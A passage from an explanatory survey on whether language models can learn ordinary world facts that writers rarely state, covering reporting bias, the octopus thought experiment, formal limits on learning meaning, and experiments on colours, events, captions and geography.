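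A learner could also apply what it has learned about how people write on other subjects. If a corpus contains both official statistics and ordinary prose about road accidents, the learner can infer that people overreport the unusual, then assume that they do the same with bananas. Julian Michael, a researcher on language and machine learning, raised a similar possibility in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He suggested that a model that had inferred reporting bias might encode facts in a way that kept it from reporting them. Its output would then be a poor guide to what it had learned. A model that continues "the sheep was" with "black" may have learned that most sheep are white and that writers don't say so.

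There is some evidence that language models can learn about the sources of their training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on other text that confirmed what the reliable sources said. Reliability is different from a mention rate, but in both cases the learner has to infer something about the writers before it can interpret what they wrote.

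### What no learner can extract

Information theory puts a general limit on all such inferences, called the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, T the text, and Z whatever a learner ends up with after processing the text. The mutual information I(W;T) is the average number of bits by which knowing T reduces one's uncertainty about W. If the learner has no contact with the world except through T, then

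I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;T).

Processing text can lose information about the world but can't add any. This extends the earlier point about two worlds that produce exactly the same text to cases where the text narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one.

The inequality concerns all the information in the corpus, including what nobody has noticed there, so a learner could still discover things that no writer knew. It also does not account for how much computation the learner would need. The product of two large prime numbers fully determines the primes, but finding them may take impractically long. Text could likewise contain facts that no practical learner would ever extract.

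The inequality also does not prevent a learner from being right about things the text leaves open. Someone who assumes that people mention the unexpected will choose World A over World B, and she will be right about our world. The extra information comes from her assumption, and ultimately from whatever made it a good one, such as experience of other people. A network's assumptions come from its design and from what it has learned on other subjects. If one of these assumptions is false for bananas, the text about bananas will not show that it is false.

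Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a limit of this kind for what speakers mean. They use an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to a workmate. The word means a stone slab, but the builder means "bring me the slab", and the workmate understands him because both are standing on the building site. Let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context that speaker and listener share. The uncertainty that remains when someone has only the utterance splits into two parts:

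H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The term H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that would remain even for a listener who was there, and it is usually small. I(M; C | U) is the ambiguity that the context would have removed. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the sum of the two terms limits how accurately any system can recover the meaning from the utterance, including "a perfect learner trained on infinite data". For example, if an utterance leaves four meanings equally likely, no system can pick the right one more than a quarter of the time. Cheng and Cotterell tested the theory on artificial languages, on Mandarin sentences that leave out the pronoun, and on descriptions of colours.

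The result makes precise why an overhearer struggles to understand Garfinkel's couple. The more two people share, the more their meaning depends on context, and the lower the limit on what anyone else can understand. But this limit is less severe for a language model than it first appears, because context in this theory means everything apart from the current utterance. That includes what the speakers said earlier, which a model can often read. Only the context that never entered the text is out of reach.

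### The octopus

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets.

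In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It can only recall how B responded to similar messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't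 give her a useful answer.

Bender and Koller describe the speakers' messages on the cable as "a projection of their communicative intents". Sutskever also called text a projection, but of the world. He thinks a good enough predictor can work backwards from the projection to its source, but Bender and Koller consider this hopeless without some independent access to what the speakers intend.

One of their predictions failed within months. They had given an arithmetic problem and the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered the plea for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" They wrote that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2, and argued that it was beyond any pure language model. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the same prompts to its successor, GPT-3, which had also learned from text alone. It got the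 arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. But Michael points out that the stories were meant to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to serve as tests. GPT-3 had probably read official advice about bears, so repeating some of it is little evidence that it could handle an emergency nobody had described.

Michael replies that the octopus may need very little outside help. Suppose it has never seen a colour but has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed out. It then comes ashore, and A shows it what the ends of each scale look like. It can now use "lavender" correctly without anyone ever pointing to something lavender. Michael asks when it learned the word's meaning, and the only answer he can accept is "partly underwater, and partly on land". In the online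 discussion of the paper, Bender allowed that a little outside help of this kind, combined with the structure of language, could in principle take a system a long way.

Researchers still disagree about how much initial grounding a learner needs and whether text could supply it. In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub and must then run a program. They say this is impossible, because code doesn't include information about how to execute it. But they acknowledge that programmers also publish unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a function should return for a given input. They consider these tests partial grounding, which the learner can use only if its makers have equipped it to recognise them. Michael doubts that it needs any special equipment, because predicting the next token of a unit test often means working out what the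 function returns, so ordinary training already rewards the model for learning this.

Other replies question the definition of meaning. On one philosophical view, a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words and thoughts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Piantadosi and Hill, who argue on this basis that text can supply important parts of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the object a name refers to and the name's sense, which is roughly how the name presents the object. If meaning includes sense, the octopus may have some of it. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the thought experiment is strongest if only causal or informational contact with things can ground a representation. Some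 philosophers think that sharing a structure with the world could also be enough.

Evidence of shared structure bears on another test that Bender and Koller proposed. A model is given English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies that one can map a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents words, precisely onto those of a vision model, so that the position of "dog" among other words picks out the right visual concept. If fitting the map takes a few labelled examples, those examples are a toehold in Michael's sense.

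Most of this matters less for the implicit-world hypothesis than the heated debate suggests. The octopus could know that coconuts are hard, that they grow on palms and that people drink from them, and still be unable to pick one out of a pile. Bender and Koller show that it can't connect the word to the fruit, which is a real problem if it has to build a catapult, but they don't show that it lacks the facts about coconuts.

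### What can be proved

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the dispute about unit tests. Its learner can ask an all-knowing source whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, any finite number of times for each expression. Real text provides less, because it covers only the questions writers happened to raise. The learner must give each expression an internal representation from which one can tell, for any context, which expressions are equal.

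A learner can work out which expressions are equal if each expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. In the proof, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the source confirms that one equals the expression, then uses that string's position to represent the expression. "2+6" and "8" therefore get the same number. This groups equal expressions together but doesn't show the learner what any of them stands for outside the language.

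The procedure fails when an expression's value can depend on context, as with pronouns and variables. To prove that no other procedure works in general, Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programs around a secret number, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some visible number is smaller than the secret one. Suppose a learner has tried visible numbers up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. The secret number could be infinite or 1,001, and the programs for those two cases give different answers only for visible numbers the learner hasn't tried. However many numbers the learner tries before stopping, there will still be two possibilities like these that it can't tell apart.

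This strict standard allows no errors, even in contexts that may never come up. If the visible numbers stay below a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to learn all that matters about the secret number. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code. Their theorem rules out a perfect guarantee from text alone, but a learner that accepts some risk of error could still do well.

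A year later, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) examined whether a learner could find out from text which sentences entail which. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", because the second must be true if the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen obtained a more positive result by adding the assumption that writers follow Grice, which means they try to be informative, keep things short and never repeat what the reader can already work out. Such a writer would hardly ever follow "I have two cats" with "I have a cat".

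In a world of such writers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end).

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it stops after x. The left side compares adding y to x with stopping. The right side compares saying y twice with saying it once. If the two sides are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, so y must follow from x. We can therefore learn that one sentence follows from another without anyone stating it, because people tend to leave out what they have already implied.

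The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probabilities. Estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly as much as GPT-3 learned from. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much. But in a simulation with three possible states of the world and seven utterances, models trained on up to 10 million artificial texts distinguished pairs with an entailment from pairs without one better than chance.

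The paper also gives a more general theorem that any relation of meaning can be recovered from an ideal model if, for every two candidate accounts of what the sentences mean, at least one text differs in probability between them. The theorem doesn't provide a method of recovery or guarantee that a computer could carry one out. The same condition applies to facts about the world, and the banana example doesn't meet it because every text is equally probable in World A and World B.

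### When real writers depart from the theory

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the entailment test on real language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. The models' probabilities could be used to detect entailment well above chance, and more accurately in models that predicted text better. But on the broad collections, entailed sentences were more likely to follow, although under the theory they should have been less likely. For some narrower constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or", the direction the theory predicted worked better.

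To find out why, they searched books, news, Wikipedia, product reviews and online answers for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. If writers avoided redundancy as the theory assumes, at most about one sentence in 20,000 should be redundant. They found about one in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news articles. About 44 per cent of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier point, and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer, complaining about the fruit in his beer, stressed that it was "Not an orange- a lemon." Another described a restaurant's watery oysters at length and concluded that they were fairly disappointing.

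Merrill and colleagues first considered whether the test worked backwards because writers repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. When they adjusted the test for this, the result was still reversed. They think a more likely cause is that writers explaining something often give the reasons for a conclusion and then state it. They also acknowledge that the models may estimate some probabilities badly, especially those of repeated sentences, because they tend to copy.

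A theory of what people leave out can mislead anyone who uses it to recover unstated facts. Here the text contained the information, but a learner that took Grice's maxim too literally would have interpreted it backwards. Merrill and colleagues fitted a small statistical model to labelled examples, giving it only the four probabilities in the equation. With the labels to guide it, the model largely settled on the reversed direction. The reversal also qualifies the earlier account of reporting bias, because people leave out what is obvious but often state what they have just made obvious.

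### Cities and strangers

Experiments have recovered unstated facts in several settings. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan tested whether the relative locations of the 50 largest cities in the United States could be recovered from newspaper text. They scored the similarity of every pair of cities using latent semantic analysis, which treats two words as similar if they occur in similar passages, even if they never occur together. A second program then placed the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together.

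The cities' estimated positions correlated with their real longitude and latitude. A simpler method, which counted how often the names occurred near each other, gave the same result. Word statistics also yielded population estimates, and the estimates of both location and population resembled those of human volunteers. Reporters did not have to state where any city was, because neighbouring cities share weather, roads, sports rivalries and business, and so are mentioned in similar contexts.

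Those shared contexts also make the map approximate. Two distant cities with large film or oil industries may end up too close together. Similarity scores also can't show which way is north, since an upside-down or mirrored map fits them equally well. To compare the map with an atlas, one has to line it up using the known positions of some cities. Like the octopus with its colour scales, the method recovers how things are related to one another but needs outside information to connect them to the world.

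Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could put scattered clues together by itself. They took models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on statements of the distance between a well-known city and an unknown one, labelled only with a made-up name. No single training document identified the unknown city. One distance leaves a whole circle of possible places, and a second can still leave two. Paris, for example, is about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid and 1,100 from Rome, but so is a spot in Algeria, which only a third distance rules out.

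After training, the model could identify the unknown city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about the city, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models trained on the results of single coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function that connected them. In some cases, training worked where showing a model the same examples in a prompt had failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures.

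This is strong evidence that training on text can teach a model a fact that no document states. It is weaker evidence about reporting bias, because the distances were accurate and the researchers had no reason to leave out the dull ones. The model also already knew a lot of geography, much of which people have written down explicitly. It had to combine clues, but not work out why someone had provided them.

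In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer personal facts from ordinary writing. They collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes from the comments, including location, income, age and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 per cent of the time. In one of their illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers associate with Melbourne. The complaint suggests that the writer lives there.

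The commuter did not intend to reveal a location. The clue works because other people have described hook turns and where drivers make them, so the model can connect an unexplained remark with a fact stated elsewhere. Models could still make such inferences after software had removed names and other obvious identifiers. But the researchers got the correct answers from people who had read the same profiles and could look things up, so the test included only attributes that a careful human could infer with some confidence. The 85 per cent score therefore doesn't measure the share of all facts about these 520 people that could be recovered, which must be far smaller.

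Since then, attention has moved from describing writers to identifying them by name. Gwern Branwen's bibliography of such work, the *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023), includes several reports from 2026 of Claude Opus 4.7 recognising people by their prose. In one listed article, the journalist Kelsey Piper writes that an AI needs only 150 words to identify her. A 2025 entry describes how OpenAI's o3 model built a profile of someone from the links he had saved to read later. These are individual reports and don't give a success rate for the general public. Piper has published a great deal under her own name, so a model has plenty to compare with an unsigned passage. If someone has never published anything, a model would have no earlier writing to match, though a passing mention of a hook turn could still reveal her city.

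## Do language models know the ordinary facts that people rarely write down?

Large language models know many ordinary facts that people seldom state. In studies from 2020 and 2021, small models mostly repeated the distortions in their training text, and some researchers concluded that any model trained only on text would do the same. Larger models later got simple facts right, such as the usual colour of a carrot, so that conclusion was wrong for facts of this kind. Models that connect words with pictures have had a different problem, because the captions they learn from leave out much of what a picture shows.

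### The first tests

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using language models instead of word counts. They used US statistics to estimate how often a person does various things in a lifetime, from blinking to dying. Then they looked at which verbs three models predicted after phrases such as "The person is". Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a missing word from the text on both sides of it, while GPT-2 continues a text from left to right.

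The models gave some probability to every action, including those the word counts missed. Their estimates for eating and blinking were closer to reality than the counts were, but their estimates for thinking and breathing were further from it, and they overestimated how often rare events such as dying happen even more than the counts did. Overall, the word counts were slightly closer to reality than any of the three models. They scored 2.94 on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which is zero when they match, while RoBERTa scored 3.08 and BERT and GPT-2 each scored 3.77.

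Each model's errors reflected the text it was trained on. BERT's top prediction after "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suspect that BERT overestimated how often people die because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated how often people are arrested or murdered.

This test could penalize a model for predicting text well. After "The person is", a good predictor should assign "killed" a higher probability than "breathing", because people write it more often. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not estimates of frequency, though researchers often treated them as a sign of what a model rated as plausible. A test of what a model has learned about the world has to use sentences whose most likely ending is the true one.

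They also asked for the outcomes of everyday events. When the prompt said that a man turned on a tap, one model continued with water running in a steady stream, but small versions of GPT-2 produced "the fire broke out", and a larger one described the man's blood spraying everywhere. When the prompt said that a man received a parking ticket, he paid it in one continuation and was arrested in others. When the models had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects, the best model was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always choosing the position that more often held the correct answer.

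As the previous section described, a phrase like "but it didn't break" reveals what people normally expect. Shwartz and Choi tried to use this by having the models also score sentences in which an expected outcome failed to happen. Four of the five models they tried did worse, as models of that generation couldn't interpret these clues in the text. One model accepted a sentence in which a cook ran out of onions, "yet, for some reason the cook's eyes did not water". It connected onions with watering eyes but missed that running out of onions gives no reason to expect tears.

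### The colours of 521 objects

Colour became the main test case because it is easy to check and people often don't mention it. Shwartz and Choi had tested colours too, but they took the right answers from Wikipedia sentences, in which the most common colour for a banana was green. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, avoided this problem by asking crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours, then averaging the ratings. They rejected any batch of ratings in which spinach was not mostly green.

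They then sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that could be almost any colour, such as shirts. In Google's collection of scanned books, a colour word came directly before the object's name in about 20% of mentions of the any-colour objects, but in fewer than 6% of mentions of the single-colour ones. Writers were thus more than three times as likely to specify the colour when readers couldn't guess it.

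For the single-colour objects, the most common colour word in the books was correct 43.9 per cent of the time. The best of 14 text-only models, a version of RoBERTa, scored 42.9 per cent, even though the researchers used the question template that best suited each model for each object. The models' rankings of the colours were also closer to the word counts than to the human ratings. Paik and colleagues concluded that a model's understanding of language is "naturally limited by text-only training".

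They found some evidence that pictures helped. They trained a small add-on program to read colours from the internal representations of several models, including CLIP, which had learned from pictures and their captions. After training on 311 objects, the program's predictions for new objects had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.64 for CLIP and about 0.55 for the best text-only models. CLIP had a real advantage, but the text-only models did far better than one would expect from their direct answers.

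A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger text-only models on the same objects. Each model had to complete a sentence of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color", usually after seeing completed examples about other objects. The table gives the results for single-colour objects after five examples. Size is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The two correlations compare the model's ranking of the eleven colours with the human ratings and with the word counts.

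| Source of the answer | Size | Correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | – | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 billion | 19.7% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
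| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Small GPT-3 models did worse than the word counts. As the models grew, they first became more like the counts, but the largest one then became less like them and more like the human ratings. Google's PaLM became less like the counts with each increase in size. The shift looks modest, but it could never have been very large, because the counts have a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, and even a model that matched people perfectly would have that same correlation with the counts.

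Many of the remaining errors were debatable. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's wrong answers and found only one clear mistake, in which the model called a picnic basket red. In the others, it called mangoes yellow where human raters favoured orange, or sinks white where they favoured grey.

Without the five examples, accuracy fell sharply, to 53.0 per cent for the largest PaLM model and 71.2 per cent for the largest GPT-3 model. Examples about other objects can't teach a model the colour of a carrot, so it must already have had much of this information and needed a clearer indication of what kind of answer was required. Wording mattered for the same reason. Over all 521 objects, and with no examples, GPT-3 named the typical colour 55.5 per cent of the time when the sentence used "most", 27.3 per cent when it used "some" and 22.5 per cent when it used "few". These results fit Michael's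 suggestion that a model may have learned more about the world than its ordinary continuations show. The low scores of 2020 and 2021 may therefore be partly due to the questions. However, using a single fixed question lowered the score of the best small model, RoBERTa, to 7.3 per cent, below the one in eleven expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues are cautious about what caused the improvement. Their word counts covered only phrases of two or three words, such as "green banana". A longer passage may state the usual colour, and a large model may be better at remembering long passages. Statements with "most" may also be more reliable than bare phrases, because people write "a blue carrot" when they see one but don't write "most carrots are blue". In either case, the models would have learned the fact from the few places where someone states it. The result would then be evidence that they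 can ignore misleading counts, not that they can infer what nobody wrote. Only a search of the training text could settle this, but Liu and colleagues used Google Books and Wikipedia as stand-ins for it.

The comparison between GPT-3 models has another weakness, because the largest learned from text up to June 2021 and the smaller ones only up to October 2019. The PaLM models are a better guide to the effect of size, since models in one family usually share training data. Liu and colleagues also thought it was too early to extend the result from typical colours to visual reasoning in general.

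### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Events are harder for a model than an object's colour, because they depend on who does what to whom. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested models on this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the people or things involved. "The teacher bought the laptop" describes an ordinary event, and "The laptop bought the teacher" describes an impossible one. "The nanny tutored the boy" is likely, while "The boy tutored the nanny" is unlikely but possible.

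For models that read from left to right, a sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

score(S) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

A model passes if it scores the plausible sentence higher than its partner. Since both sentences contain the same words, a model can't pass just by preferring common words. Kauf and colleagues ran this test on five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the 30-billion-parameter MPT. They left out models that had been trained further after learning to predict text.

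On pairs with an impossible event, the models were right 93 to 98 per cent of the time, and people were always right. On pairs like the nanny and the boy, the models were right 74 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people. Larger models did better on these pairs, but even MPT did worse than people. The models also did worse than people on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", scoring 86 to 93 per cent compared with 99 per cent. The thing won in those pairs is never alive, so trouble telling two people's roles apart doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty with unlikely events.

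Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation. People write about unlikely events out of proportion to how often they happen, so a model may come to expect them about as much as likely ones. Almost nobody writes about impossible events, so the model rightly gives them a low probability. If this is correct, facts with occasional, newsworthy exceptions would be harder to learn from text than facts with none, such as the basic facts that worried Gordon and Van Durme. For example, a corpus contains many mentions of laptops and of purchases, and a learner can notice that a laptop is never the buyer.

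Another explanation assumes the models know less about the world. English verbs restrict what can go with them, and "buy" normally needs a living buyer. A model that had learned this restriction would reject the laptop sentence without knowing anything else about laptops. Kauf and colleagues found some support for this by probing, which means testing whether a fact can be read off a model's internal activity. A simple classifier that had learned to separate possible from impossible events did much worse at separating likely from unlikely ones. The researchers suggest testing impossible events that break no such restriction, such as a woman giving birth to her own mother.

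The models' knowledge was also tied to particular words. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, changing "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The instructor purchased the computer", for example, people's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.90, while the highest correlation for any model was 0.56. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since "purchased" is rarer than "bought" and a model that predicts text should assign it a lower probability. Many implausible sentences therefore scored higher than plausible ones merely because their words were more common, so a sentence's probability is not a reliable measure of what the model has learned about whether the event could happen.

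*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024) extended this kind of test to other areas of everyday knowledge. The model has to match a short text with the context that makes it plausible. For example, given that the door is now on Lena's left, the model might have to choose whether she had been facing it and turned right or turned left. Models did best on social knowledge, such as who is helping whom, and worst on spatial and physical knowledge. The earlier account of reporting bias would predict this order. Novels, news and gossip are largely about what people do to each other, and their writers seldom need to say which side of someone a door was on. The spatial items may also be harder because they require working out a change of position, not just recalling a fact.

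### What captions leave out

Pictures may not supply what text leaves out about where things are, because most models that handle pictures learn what is in them from captions, which people also write. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues studied what caption writers omit, and whether larger models and datasets make up for it, in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026).

They used Grice's theory of conversation to predict that captions would contain little about spatial relations, number, absence, or what comes before and after. Someone captioning a photo of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters and leave it unclear whose left is meant. The same person will write "a group of cats" without counting them, won't mention that there are no parrots, and won't add that a ball in a boy's hand will fall after he throws it.

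To check, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of image captions for words that can signal spatial relations, negation or counting, such as "left of", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then examined 100 examples of each type in each collection to see how many described the picture, since "under" in "jeans under $25" refers to a price rather than a position. In LAION-2B, which contains about two billion captions from the web, they estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions describe a spatial relation, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent. That is still about two million captions with spatial relations, so this information is rare rather than missing. Their list of spatial phrases was also short. It left out "on", for example, because captions mostly use it in phrases like "on sale".

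They then tested models with multiple-choice questions about pictures, though for counting they asked some models to give a number instead. Each spatial picture showed two household objects, and the model had to say whether one was on, under, left of or right of the other. For the time questions, the model had to say whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. OpenCLIP was trained only on LAION, Molmo is an open model trained on more carefully collected data, and o1 is a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024. People score 100 per cent on all four tests.

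| Type of information | Share of LAION captions | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | Molmo 7B-D | OpenAI o1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26% | 88% | 98% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 60% | 84% | 88% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 13% | 41% | 65% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 59% | 81% | 97% | 50% |

OpenCLIP scored close to chance on spatial relations and time, and did best on number, the type that appears most often in its captions. It scored below chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". Given captions such as "a photo of a chair that is not red", it preferred those that named a colour or other quality the object did have, which were the wrong answers.

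Kamath and colleagues measured the effect of scale by comparing 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which differed in size, training time and number of training captions (80 million, 400 million or two billion). Bigger models and more data steadily improve this kind of model at recognising objects, but they brought no clear improvement on spatial relations or time, and very little on negation, where the error rate stayed near 87 per cent. Counting did improve, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Kamath and colleagues' explanation is that collecting more captions doesn't change how people write them.

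Captions from other languages didn't help much either, although earlier research had found that people from different cultures mention different things in the same picture, and that adding translated captions makes models better at classifying images. A version of OpenCLIP also trained on translated captions did worse than the English-only version on three of the four tests, and only slightly better on negation. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit these things. The evidence for that is thin, because they tested only one small model, trained it on English translations of the captions, and report no counts of what the original captions said. Most of the other research described here also used English. The colour ratings used eleven English colour words, and Kauf and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other languages.

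In the clearest part of the study, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions. The first came from COCO, a well-known collection whose makers had told writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The second and third came from two newer collections, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, and asked for the number and position of objects. The researchers wrote the fourth set themselves and asked for all four types of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each type under each set of instructions.

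| Type of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before and after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People could easily describe number, position, absence and time, and did so when asked. The instructions mostly affected only what they asked for, so asking about number and position did almost nothing to increase mentions of time. Asking for longer captions didn't solve the problem either. When writers had to produce at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, they mentioned positions and numbers about twice as often, but none of their 50 captions mentioned an absence or what came before or after. Having a language model write the captions didn't remove the bias, because the model had learned from human writing. GPT-4, which wrote much of the LLaVA-1.5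 data, often confused left and right.

Better captions should produce better models, but the direct evidence for this is weak. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting. This matched the share of captions that involved counting when people wrote them under the team's instructions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The team lacked the resources to collect captions on a large scale and train a model on them from scratch.

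The study's title is also stronger than its results. The tests of scale used only OpenCLIP, which is trained to pick the right caption for a picture out of a batch. If only one picture in the batch contains a cat and a dog, the model can find its caption without encoding which animal is on the left. This training does little to reward learning about position even when captions mention it, so the model's failures may come partly from the way it learns. Molmo does much better on spatial relations than its captions would suggest, but it was also trained on data that marks where objects are in a picture, and the researchers left that data out of their counts. By 2024 several commercial models scored above 95 per cent on the spatial test, but their makers don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better data made the difference.

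### Why typical colours were easier

Liu's and Kamath's results seem to conflict, because Liu's group found that scale overcomes reporting bias and Kamath's found that it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how colours combine with other concepts. Black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, so a model that has seen "black" and "horse" often enough can handle a black horse even if captions seldom mention one. "Before" doesn't carry over from one case to another in this way, because the moments before a football match and before an exam look nothing alike. A model therefore needs many more examples of "before" than of "black", but captions contain far fewer.

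The two groups also asked for different kinds of fact. Liu and colleagues asked what colour carrots usually are, which a model can work out from what people have written about carrots. Kamath and colleagues asked where an object was in a particular picture. Their pictures showed objects on, under, left of and right of others in equal numbers, so a model that relied only on where cups usually stand would have done no better than chance. General text can't reveal where a cup is in a photograph that nobody has described. To answer, a model needs the picture and must have learned what "left of" looks like.

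For this reason, the caption study is weaker evidence against the implicit-world hypothesis than it first seems. Books and web pages are full of "before", "not" and "six", so a text-only model has plenty of material for learning how people use them, but text that ties those words to a visible scene is scarce. The study does support the objectors' point that more text of the same kind tends to have the same gaps, since four changes to the instructions improved the content of captions more than billions of additional captions could have.

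### Results from late 2026

By November 2026, the best models made few mistakes on simple everyday questions, and most of those mistakes involved pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions were in 136 groups of four close variants, which differed in details such as names or layout. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several models from earlier in the year had got wrong.

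The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. People working alone with pen and paper scored 90.8 per cent on the original question from each group, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three in four people could solve. The models did less well when they had to be consistent. The five best answered all four variants in a group correctly on all four tries for an average of 86 per cent of groups.

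A model that was right 97 per cent of the time and erred at random would give sixteen correct answers in a row in only about 61 per cent of groups (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher, so the errors cluster in certain questions and the models answer most of the others correctly every time. The best models' weak spots are mostly visual. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers across the test, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

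This is encouraging, but the exam tests only a little everyday knowledge directly. Just 16 of its 544 questions concern basic physics, such as gravity or the fact that hidden objects still exist. Pictures appear in 58 per cent of the questions, and the leading models also learn from images, so their scores don't show what they learned from text.

Harder visual tests show which abilities are weak. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, and for 16 per cent of them, none of eight models answered correctly in any of three attempts. For counting questions, the figure was 62 per cent. These figures exclude OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and came first or joint first in 14 of the 21 abilities tested, but trailed another model on colour perception.

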